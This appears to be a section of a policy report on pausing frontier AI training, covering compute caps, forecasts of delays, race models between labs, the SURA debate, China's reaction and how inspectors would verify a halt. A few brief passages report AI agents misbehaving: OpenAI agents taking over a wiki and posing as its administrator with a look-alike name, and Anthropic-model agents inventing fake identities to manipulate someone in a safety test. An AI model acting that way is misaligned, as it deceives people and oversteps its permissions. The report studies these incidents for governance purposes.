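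They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at sizes of up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A correction in how developers divide compute between weights and data added a further 3.7-fold gain. Together these two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct. The extrapolation is very long, from small models to runs of 10²² operations, but the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in slope were wrong by a quarter.

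Some measured progress therefore involves no new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues consider a Transformer with a refinement called mixture of experts, which makes it about twice as efficient at any size. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year because each year's training run is larger than the last. A cap on the size of training runs would end that growth immediately.

The Transformer appears in both studies. Eight chips were enough to invent it, but only far larger runs produced the 352-fold advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple formula for an extreme case of this kind. The usual assumption is that capability C equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

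C = min(A, T) × T

so better algorithms are useless until there is enough compute to exploit them. Start with A and T both at 10, which makes C equal to 100 in either formula. During a halt A triples to 30, and afterward T rises 16-fold to 160. With the usual formula, capability triples during the halt and then jumps 16-fold, to 4,800. With the alternative, capability stays at 100 during the halt and then jumps 48-fold, also to 4,800. Dependence on scale makes the halt more effective while it lasts and the jump larger when it ends.

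The formula may not hold throughout a long halt. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to do them. If they were limited to small runs for years, they could look for methods that work well at that scale.

A cap at today's frontier would also permit runs about a billion times as large as Gundlach's smallest experiments. An invention as good as the Transformer would be very valuable at that size, and the cap would only stop its value from growing further. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to show how much of a measured efficiency gain might depend on larger scale. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The first year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold.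 At the first year's scale, the new methods give only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks the real difference is probably small too, and asks companies to publish the data. But this difference reflects only the benefit of using a method at larger scale. The company may also have needed a growing supply of compute to find the method.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest slower progress under a cap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model design 3.7 times, together less than a doubling each year. They think research on model design mattered mainly because it made very large runs possible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to nearly 5,000-fold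 growth in compute, and only a 7.5-fold gain to methods that all developers share. On those figures, progress would continue at about 19% of its usual speed if compute stopped growing, instead of 41%. However, the study omits reasoning models, and individual developers' private methods made a difference of up to 61-fold.

### Nine years or one

Early in 2026, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, which Gould and Bostock used to test Amodei's waiting period, used it to estimate how a halt in compute growth would affect AI progress. The forecaster assumed that compute for both experiments and final training runs would stop growing at the start of 2027, but that existing chips would keep working and developers could still train models of the size they already train. By default, the model predicted that AI would automate coding in 2030, three years after the start of 2027. With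 the freeze, it predicted this would take twelve years, until 2039.

The result depends mostly on how much research gains from experiment compute compared with labor. The forecasters estimate from interviews and surveys that ten times as much experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many programmers working in parallel would only double productivity. Given how fast each was growing, compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. A freeze removes that contribution, and algorithmic progress averages about half its usual speed over the following twelve years. The slowdown starts small and grows. Since training runs also stop growing, overall progress falls to about a quarter of its usual speed.

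Someone who thinks good ideas matter more than experiments would get a much shorter delay from the same model. The delay also depends heavily on the date of the freeze, because developers keep the compute they already have. When the forecaster moved the freeze to the start of 2029, about 1.2 years before automated coding would have arrived, the delay was only one year.

The group has since moved its forecasts much earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they all now expect a more demanding milestone in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without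 AI.

So a freeze in January 2027 would now fall about as late in AI development as the 2029 freeze did in the older run. By analogy, it would delay automated coding by about one year, not nine. It might gain more time afterward. In the run with the 2029 freeze, the step from automated coding to superintelligence took four years instead of 1.3, because by then AI had made labor plentiful and a shortage of chips held up experiments.

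### OpenAI's accidental pause

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of the same data, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by 0.156 a year.

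If AI researchers caused the acceleration, a halt that left them at work would not remove the cause. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems around March 2026, applied two years of findings to one model, and then scaled up quickly with computing power that it had not been able to use for pretraining. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but treats it as the default that other explanations must improve on.

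If gw is right, OpenAI has already had something like a halt to larger pretraining runs, with an overhang at the end. The seven-fold figure would then exaggerate the jump, because the slow years before it include the stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the same chart, though the models are almost three years apart. The test data come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

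OpenAI's models improved a great deal during those years anyway. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a halt that covers only pretraining would still allow. Lorica reports that Anthropic raises the same objection to a limit on pretraining, and adds that labs could spend the time looking for better training methods.

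According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Pachocki proposes that labs agree on levels of loss and other measurements, and not cross each level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on loss doesn't loosen as pretraining methods improve, because it applies to the result. But it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so it would have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

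### When the researchers are models

Existing models would remain available during a halt to training, and they already do a good part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research the company's model Claude performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, sorted them into types, and had Claude rate how far AI carried out each type. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

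A quarter of the work may not account for a quarter of the progress, and Claude was assessing its own work. METR (2026) also warns that AI agents may do well on textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms at the frontier. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates a two-fold acceleration at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of it to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges significant uncertainty, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic is merely benefiting from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models had a similar two-fold acceleration in 2024,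 when AI agents were too weak to explain it.

Even if AI deserves most of the credit for better algorithms, a halt to training would stop the models from getting better at research, and developers could only run more copies. Suppose the number of copies grows 16-fold over a three-year halt, along with the world's chips. By the AI Futures estimates, 16 times as much coding labor would make research only about 1.5 times as productive, while using 16 times as much compute for experiments instead would make it about three times as productive. A government that wants to slow research should therefore limit experiments first and worry somewhat less about how many copies of today's models are writing code. But these estimates extrapolate from laboratories run by people and might not hold for one staffed mostly by models.

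### Stopping training or stopping research

Some critics expect a training pause to make algorithms improve faster, because it would push talented people into research. This argument has some merit. Staff who used to manage enormous training runs would need other work, and a small group could compete with the largest companies on methods alone, since nobody could outspend it on training. But research would lose the new revenue and better AI assistants that normally speed it up.

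We can put a rough upper limit on the effect. At OpenAI, experiments used more compute than final training runs in 2024, so moving the chips from final runs to experiments would less than double the compute for experiments. By the AI Futures estimates, a doubling makes research about 32% more productive. Doubling the staff who work on algorithms as well would add at most about 18%, even with a generous allowance for talent. With both changes, research would go 1.55 times as fast, and efficiency would rise 5.5-fold a year instead of three-fold. Overall progress would still be slower than without a halt, because the five-fold growth in training compute would be gone.

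| What stops | Yearly growth in effective compute | Speed compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15× | 100% |
| Growth of training runs, with staff and chips moved to research | 5.5× | 63% |
| Growth of training runs, with research unchanged | 3× | 41% |
| Growth of training runs and of experiment compute | 1.7× | 20% |
| All capability research, fully enforced | 1× | 0% |

The fourth row uses the AI Futures Model's average over twelve years, so a short halt would slow progress less than that row shows. The table also leaves out reinforcement learning. If a halt fails to cover it, the speeds in the second and third rows could be much higher.

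Only the policy in the last row, a halt to all capability research, keeps a compute cap from loosening, and it is much harder to enforce. Barnett's 2026 paper argues that governments would need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could track researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret program. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that won't let inspectors into its military data centers probably won't open its classified research either.

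AI models that can do research would make a research halt even harder to enforce. Inspectors can interview scientists and notice when they leave a university department, but a model that can do the same work fits on a few chips and can be switched to another project without a visible absence. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett doubts that a government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a model that can do research. Inspectors would have to monitor what people use models for, as well as what they train. A research halt would therefore be easier to enforce if it began before models could do most of the research.

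## Who gains the lead when careful developers stop

The calculations so far suppose that every developer stops. If only some do, the others go on training, and critics expect the wrong ones to come out in front. Their objection has four premises:

1. Developers who are willing to stop are more careful than those who carry on.
2. Those who carry on keep roughly their old speed.
3. Whoever leads when AI becomes dangerous has the most influence over what happens next.
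4. A developer with a smaller lead has less time for precautions.

If all four hold, a halt by careful developers makes a disaster more likely. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) makes this argument in terms of money in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. A company can reduce the danger from its models by monitoring their training more closely or by waiting when a situation looks risky. Both are expensive, so the company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. Decker argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks.

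### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) modeled the link between leads and precautions mathematically. In the two-team version, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher value of c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

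Suppose each team knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a level of precaution just below s − Δ, which gives it a chance of about s − Δ of winning safely. If it stays behind, the leader wins safely with probability s, and that is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. So the follower stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

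The leader takes as much precaution as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Its level of precaution is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If complete precautions take a year, a six-month lead makes Δ equal to 0.5. The table gives the chance of disaster, 1 − s.

| Enmity (e) | Six-month lead | Three-month lead | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
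| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A leader that gives up three months of a six-month lead raises the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points if e is 1 and by 50 points if e is 0.5. If the teams mind each other's success only a little, the leader loses nothing.

So far the model supports the critics. But it assumes that the two teams differ only in capability and that either would behave the same way if it were ahead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halts for a year. The rival is then six months ahead and takes the precautions that lead allows, so the chance of disaster is the same as before. In this model the worst halt is one as long as the lead, because it produces a tie, and the danger comes from a close race, whoever is winning. To conclude that a long halt is bad, critics have to show separately that the rival is less careful.

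The table also counts the halt as idle time. But the purpose of a lead is to allow time for precautions, so a leader that spends three months making its system safer has not wasted them. At e = 1, a team with a six-month lead should spend all six months on precautions.

The model simplifies by assuming that one team wins everything, precautions have no commercial value, no team copies another, and the teams cannot make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, they found that it rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that can't see its rival's progress may take precautions that it would drop if it knew how close the race was.

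### How long the lead is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate how far models that anyone can download trail closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI (2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

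The gap therefore depends on which skill is measured. A country that worries mainly about cyberattacks has about twice as much time as the general scores suggest.

These figures show how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. A three-month gap means that Kimi K3.1 Pro does about as well as the best closed model did in early September. The lead that matters for a halt is the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present level, which will be longer if the leader has been speeding up. If AI assistance has doubled the leader's pace and the rival still moves at the old one, the rival needs six months to match the leader's last three months of progress.

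Public scores also leave out models that a company has trained but not released. Anthropic's pause on releases will shrink its measured lead, though the company can keep improving models that outsiders can't test. Public benchmarks can therefore overstate how much of its lead a company loses during a halt.

### What a halt costs the leader

If the leader makes no progress during a halt and the rival keeps its speed, the leader loses a month of its lead for each month of the halt. A leader that starts three months ahead would be level with the rival after three months and three months behind after six.

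A rival close behind the leader may owe some of its speed to the leader. It can read the leader's papers, hire people who know its methods, and train its own models on answers from the leader's models, a technique called distillation. When the leader stops, the rival can still learn from the leader's existing work for a while, but it eventually runs out of new things to copy.

We can add this to the calculation with invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose the rival would manage half the leader's speed by itself, and copying adds more the further behind it is. At a gap of g months its speed is

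0.5 + g/6

where 1 is the leader's normal speed. With a gap of three months the rival moves at full speed, and the gap stays the same. When the leader stops, the gap closes and the rival gradually slows to half speed.

| Length of halt | Three-month lead, rival keeps its speed | Three-month lead, rival depends on copying | Six-and-a-half-month lead, rival keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.6 months left | 1.8 months left | 5.1 months left |
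| Three months | Level | 0.6 months left | 3.5 months left |
| Six months | Rival 3 months ahead | Rival 0.9 months ahead | 0.5 months left |
| One year | Rival 9 months ahead | Rival 3.9 months ahead | Rival 5.5 months ahead |

A rival's copying of the leader has little effect on the outcome of a short halt but matters a lot in a long one. Copying also helps the leader recover. After a six-month halt, a leader twice as fast as its rival catches up in under two months, then gradually regains its old lead. If the rival has its own ideas and its own chips, nothing restores the lead.

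RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, and that these companies are starting to fall behind as a result. If so, some of their speed came from copying other models' answers. A halt to releases would leave them no new models to copy from while the leader kept training, so it might even lengthen the lead.

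All of these figures assume that the leader stops completely, which few proposals require. A cap that stops only the growth of training runs leaves progress at about 41% of its usual speed, by the estimate in the previous section, so six months of it sets the leader back three and a half months. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for research, and kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

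A halt that hardly slows a company can't reduce its lead much. Critics who call the six-week delay an empty gesture should therefore worry less about who benefits from it, and those who fear it will let others overtake the company should admit that it is a real sacrifice.

### The quarrel over SURA

In autumn 2026 this argument divided people who largely agree that AI is dangerous. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposed a strategy he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not the race continues without them, and their employees should resign, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors. The strategy also calls for countries that take alignment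 seriously to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to race on.

Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so people also need a Plan C for a world in which the race continues. He thinks much of humanity's chance of surviving comes from carrying out Plan C well, and nobody can do that if the companies and employees who care most about alignment have left the race.

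Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then focus on making one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Whether this works depends on how long the joint lead would be. If all the leading American companies took part, it would be their lead over Chinese developers, between three months and a year on the figures above. If one of the American companies refused, it might be only a few weeks or months. Plan C therefore needs almost the same agreement among American companies as a general pause, and needs it when a company would gain the most by breaking it. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree.

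A year may also be too short. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. People disagree about who should lead partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks the problem is nearly solved, or that AI could do years of alignment research in a few months, can reasonably have more faith in Plan C.

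Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In the 2010s Alexander urged people to prefer "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest argument that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Plan C works equally well for both. A company that wrongly thinks it is the careful one will follow the same four steps, and if several companies do, they will race each other, each believing it is in the right. Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly trying to win.

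*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) reproduces Alexander's reply. His first choice is a mutual pause, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think people should press the better side to surrender. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons, but he would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stay armed. Nor would he ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil.

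Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The race model helps separate these cases. A surrender by Ukraine would be terrible because of who would win, which e measures. Pace worries about the chance that any winner causes a catastrophe, which is 1 − s. Alexander's analogies are persuasive if careful companies can build superintelligence fairly safely and other companies can't. If nobody can build it safely, there is little benefit in the more careful company winning.

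Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a pause may fail and people should prepare for that. But he thinks the world as a whole should prepare, not necessarily each person. Some people can work on Plan C while others call for a stop, and a resignation that alarms the public may help with both. He expects extreme forms of SURA to hurt Plan C and moderate forms to help it on balance, though he is unsure even of that.

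The effect of a resignation may also depend on the job. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Yair Halberstadt (2026) argues that turning down an alignment job at a leading company doesn't slow the company at all, because someone equally talented who cares less about the danger will take the job. That is plausible for one vacancy but less so if a large part of a team leaves together, and Halberstadt agrees that a coordinated resignation over a stated limit could have much more influence.

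Another of Decker's arguments for waiting is that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least the next three years. If so, companies would waste their lead by stopping now. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to match the best human researchers in 2027 unless development slows substantially, would be much less confident about those three years. Decker also expects no sudden explosion in capability, which weakens the case for protecting a short lead. If AI improves steadily and several companies stay within a few months of each other, the leader has only modest influence over what happens.

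Decker adds that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until then would be permanent. But a company that followed Plan C would face the same uncertainty. It would release its system because a rival was about to catch up, without knowing whether the system was safe.

### A halt that can be called off

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacks the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too. It defines the halt by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. Its staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the halt does not lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

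Irving's plan is a conditional halt in which one company stops first and then waits to see whether anyone follows. Under the version that Anthropic floated in June 2026, Anthropic would instead slow down once others did.

RogerDearnaley's comment gives some numbers for comparing the two approaches. Suppose AI goes well with a probability of 80% if the careful company builds it quickly, and 60% if anyone else does. By stopping alone, the careful company then gives up 20 percentage points. It could be worth doing if the example might persuade everyone to stop. Assume that a general halt would raise the chance of success to 90%, and call the chance that others follow p. A permanent stop beats going on if

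0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.8

which requires p to be over 67%. That is a lot to expect of an example.

However, the 80% applies only if the careful company wins. With rivals a few months away, it might have one chance in three of finishing first. Racing would then raise the overall chance of success only from 60% to about 67%, so a permanent stop is worthwhile if p is above 22%. Under Irving's plan, the company can resume if nobody follows. If a failed attempt reduces its chance of finishing first from a third to a quarter, the plan is worthwhile if p is above 7%. Someone who puts p at 3% should still reject the plan, but a fairly small difference of opinion about p would now change the decision.

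If a company keeps the option to resume, a rival that expects the halt to end in three months may simply carry on and use the time to gain ground. To change the rival's mind, the halt has to give it new information, such as evidence that the leader is frightened enough to give up money or that a general halt is possible. A rival that cares only about winning will treat the halt as three months to catch up.

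Irving also observes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence that depends on guesses about what others will do. He uses this against Alexander, who thinks a conditional promise is easier to obtain than an unconditional one, but it is a problem for Irving's plan too. Suppose one rival stops its largest training runs, another promises to stop in the spring, and a third says nothing. A company following Irving's plan must decide whether enough others have stopped, while its own investors and sales staff have strong reasons to say they haven't. It would do better to specify in advance which companies must do what, and by when.

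### Are the careful developers more careful?

The leading companies are hard to sort into careful and careless ones. The clearest evidence that Anthropic is careful is that it has delayed a training run and adopted a waiting period that no law required. According to RogerDearnaley, it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Another commenter, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used the following weeks for later stages of training anyway. An evaluator inside the company could check this, which outsiders can't easily do.

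OpenAI, which many supporters of Plan C would rank lower, stopped some of its training in September, though after a security failure. Its record of disclosure is worse. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Glyn Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. They created an account to pose as the site's administrator, replacing a Latin letter in the administrator's name with a Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did.

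However, a careful company can still produce a model that behaves badly. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake human identities to manipulate someone, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model's cyber safeguards were switched off for the test, so it is weak evidence about the precautions Anthropic takes with customers. But it does suggest that even the most cautious company has not solved the alignment problem.

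The objection depends on how much worse the successor would be than the company that stops. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the lead would probably pass to OpenAI or Google rather than to the world's most reckless developer. Suppose the chance of success is only five percentage points lower with the successor in charge, instead of 20. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in the race then raises the world's chance of success by less than two points. Even a permanent stop would be worthwhile if it had a 12% chance of bringing about a general halt. The case for staying in front is much stronger if every reasonably careful company stops at once, because the lead might then pass to a far worse developer.

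### Washington and Beijing

In American politics, the rival in this argument is usually China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters reports on two senior officials' responses to Amodei's September essay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI labs accountable for what they create, but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

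Both statements answer a proposal that the United States stop alone. Alexander's earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this habit. A supporter proposes that the United States and China both pause, and an opponent keeps asking what happens when only America does. As the supporter says, there are good reasons to doubt a joint pause, since China might refuse, or agree and secretly cheat, but opponents have to argue for those claims separately.

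China's government has been no more welcoming. In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead, which China's Foreign Ministry called fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026). The experts in Qi's article thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

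Beijing had an obvious reason to object, because a country that is behind gives up its chance to catch up if it agrees to slow down, and it falls further behind if its rival also withholds chips. Amodei wants the chip controls partly to create a lead that would let American companies slow down safely. This fits the race model, in which a larger lead (Δ) allows more precautions. But the controls also increase enmity (e), and if e and Δ both double, the leader can take no more precautions than before.

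Chinese experts repeated the refusal on 2 December 2026, at a Hong Kong forum on AI cooperation and governance. A Hong Kong university organized the forum with Tsinghua University in Beijing and the National University of Singapore, and speakers called for mutual trust and clear legal rules, Xie (2026) reports in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, published by the state news agency Xinhua. The South China Morning Post reported the disagreement with the American companies the next day, and Faisal (2026) relays its account in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. Gao opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another", and wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy instead. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese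 Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, similarly describes the experts as favoring continued innovation with safety measures and global cooperation.

Other Chinese statements show real alarm. In September, the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such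 an authoritative Chinese publication.

Gao advises on policy but does not decide it, and an essay in Qiushi is not an offer to negotiate. Still, the two positions are compatible, because a government can fear advanced AI and also refuse to slow down at the request of a competitor that is trying to cut off its chips. Gao was responding to American companies that wanted slower progress. The American government has not offered to stop those companies and allow inspections, so we can learn little from his answer about how Beijing would receive such an offer.

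Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This applies Irving's plan to countries. Three months of talks would use up a quarter to a half of the American lead if Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, and all of it if Raschka's estimate is right.

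### What inspectors would have to find

A joint halt holds if each side is confident that the other can't gain a decisive lead by cheating. It doesn't require inspectors to find every violation immediately. Suppose a country runs a secret program at a fraction r of normal speed. The other side discovers it after D months and needs another R months to restart its own work. By then the cheater has gained

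r × (D + R)

months of normal progress. A program at a quarter of normal speed that inspectors find after six months, with a two-month restart, gains two months. A country that was three months behind when the halt began would still be behind. If the secret program ran at full speed, the country would be five months ahead.

The speed depends mostly on how many chips the cheater can hide. By the estimate earlier in this report, the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 53 million H100s at the end of 2026. Inspectors who could account for 99.9% of them would miss 53,000, enough for five clusters of the size used in the imaginary training run. Each of these clusters would have less than 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2, so it could not keep up with the largest companies today. But the danger grows as training methods improve. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, after four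 years 10,000 hidden chips can do the work that takes 810,000 today.

A recent proposal would instead remove the chips that can train AI models. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, describes a report by a working group under the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. The group assumes that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating within a reasonable time. It concludes that a pause of at least ten years would then be feasible. Factories would stop making these chips, and governments would gradually replace most or all of the existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. The new chips would be of no practical use for training new frontier models, even if someone stole them.

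This would also remove most of the hardware overhang, because the chips that piled up during the halt would be useless for a large training run afterward. Companies could keep serving their customers, which would make the halt easier for governments to defend. But replacing the old chips would take years, and until then they would remain in data centers around the world. Inspectors would have the most work at the beginning, when the two sides trusted each other least. The new chips also wouldn't prevent approved models from helping with research on better algorithms.

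Verification would have to convince China as well as the United States. Chinese officials can't see what American companies do with their unreleased models, and they would want evidence that companies no longer announcing new models had also stopped training them. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies could supply some of that evidence, if China trusted them. A training run produces no shock wave or fallout, so neither country could rely on distant instruments, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

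False alarms could end a joint halt even if nobody cheated. If inspectors had a 2% chance each month of mistaking an innocent use of chips for a secret training run, the chance of at least one mistake over three years would be 52%. Governments would need time to investigate an alarm before letting their companies restart, and a real cheater would keep working in the meantime. A cheater working at a quarter of normal speed would make about a week's worth of normal progress during each month of investigation.

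## Whether safety knowledge comes only from building stronger systems

Suppose that every developer stops and nobody cheats. Critics still have an objection. They argue that researchers learn how to make AI safe by building powerful models and seeing what goes wrong, so a halt to building is also a halt to learning. This objection runs three claims together:

- Safety research needs access to frontier models, because weaker ones don't do the things that worry people.
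- Developers must keep training stronger models, because researchers will run out of things to learn from the present ones.
- The companies that build the models have to do the research themselves.

If a halt stopped companies from training stronger models, researchers could still study the existing ones. A company that cancels its next pretraining run still has the weights of the model it finished last month. Its staff can give that model long tasks and watch for cheating, trace the computations behind an answer, and retrain the model to see whether a fault goes away. Outsiders can do the same if the company gives them access. However, a halt worded as a ban on all training would also forbid the retraining.

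| What stops | Study of today's best models | Study of stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a size limit | Continues, including small retraining experiments | Only as far as better methods allow within the limit |
| All training, however small | Testing continues, but nobody can try out a repair | None |
| Release of new models | Continues | Continues inside the company, and for outsiders it admits |

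### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the objection. The company argued that science rarely advances quickly without close contact with what it studies, and gave four reasons why small models would not be enough. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods and faults change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models can provide convincing evidence of it.

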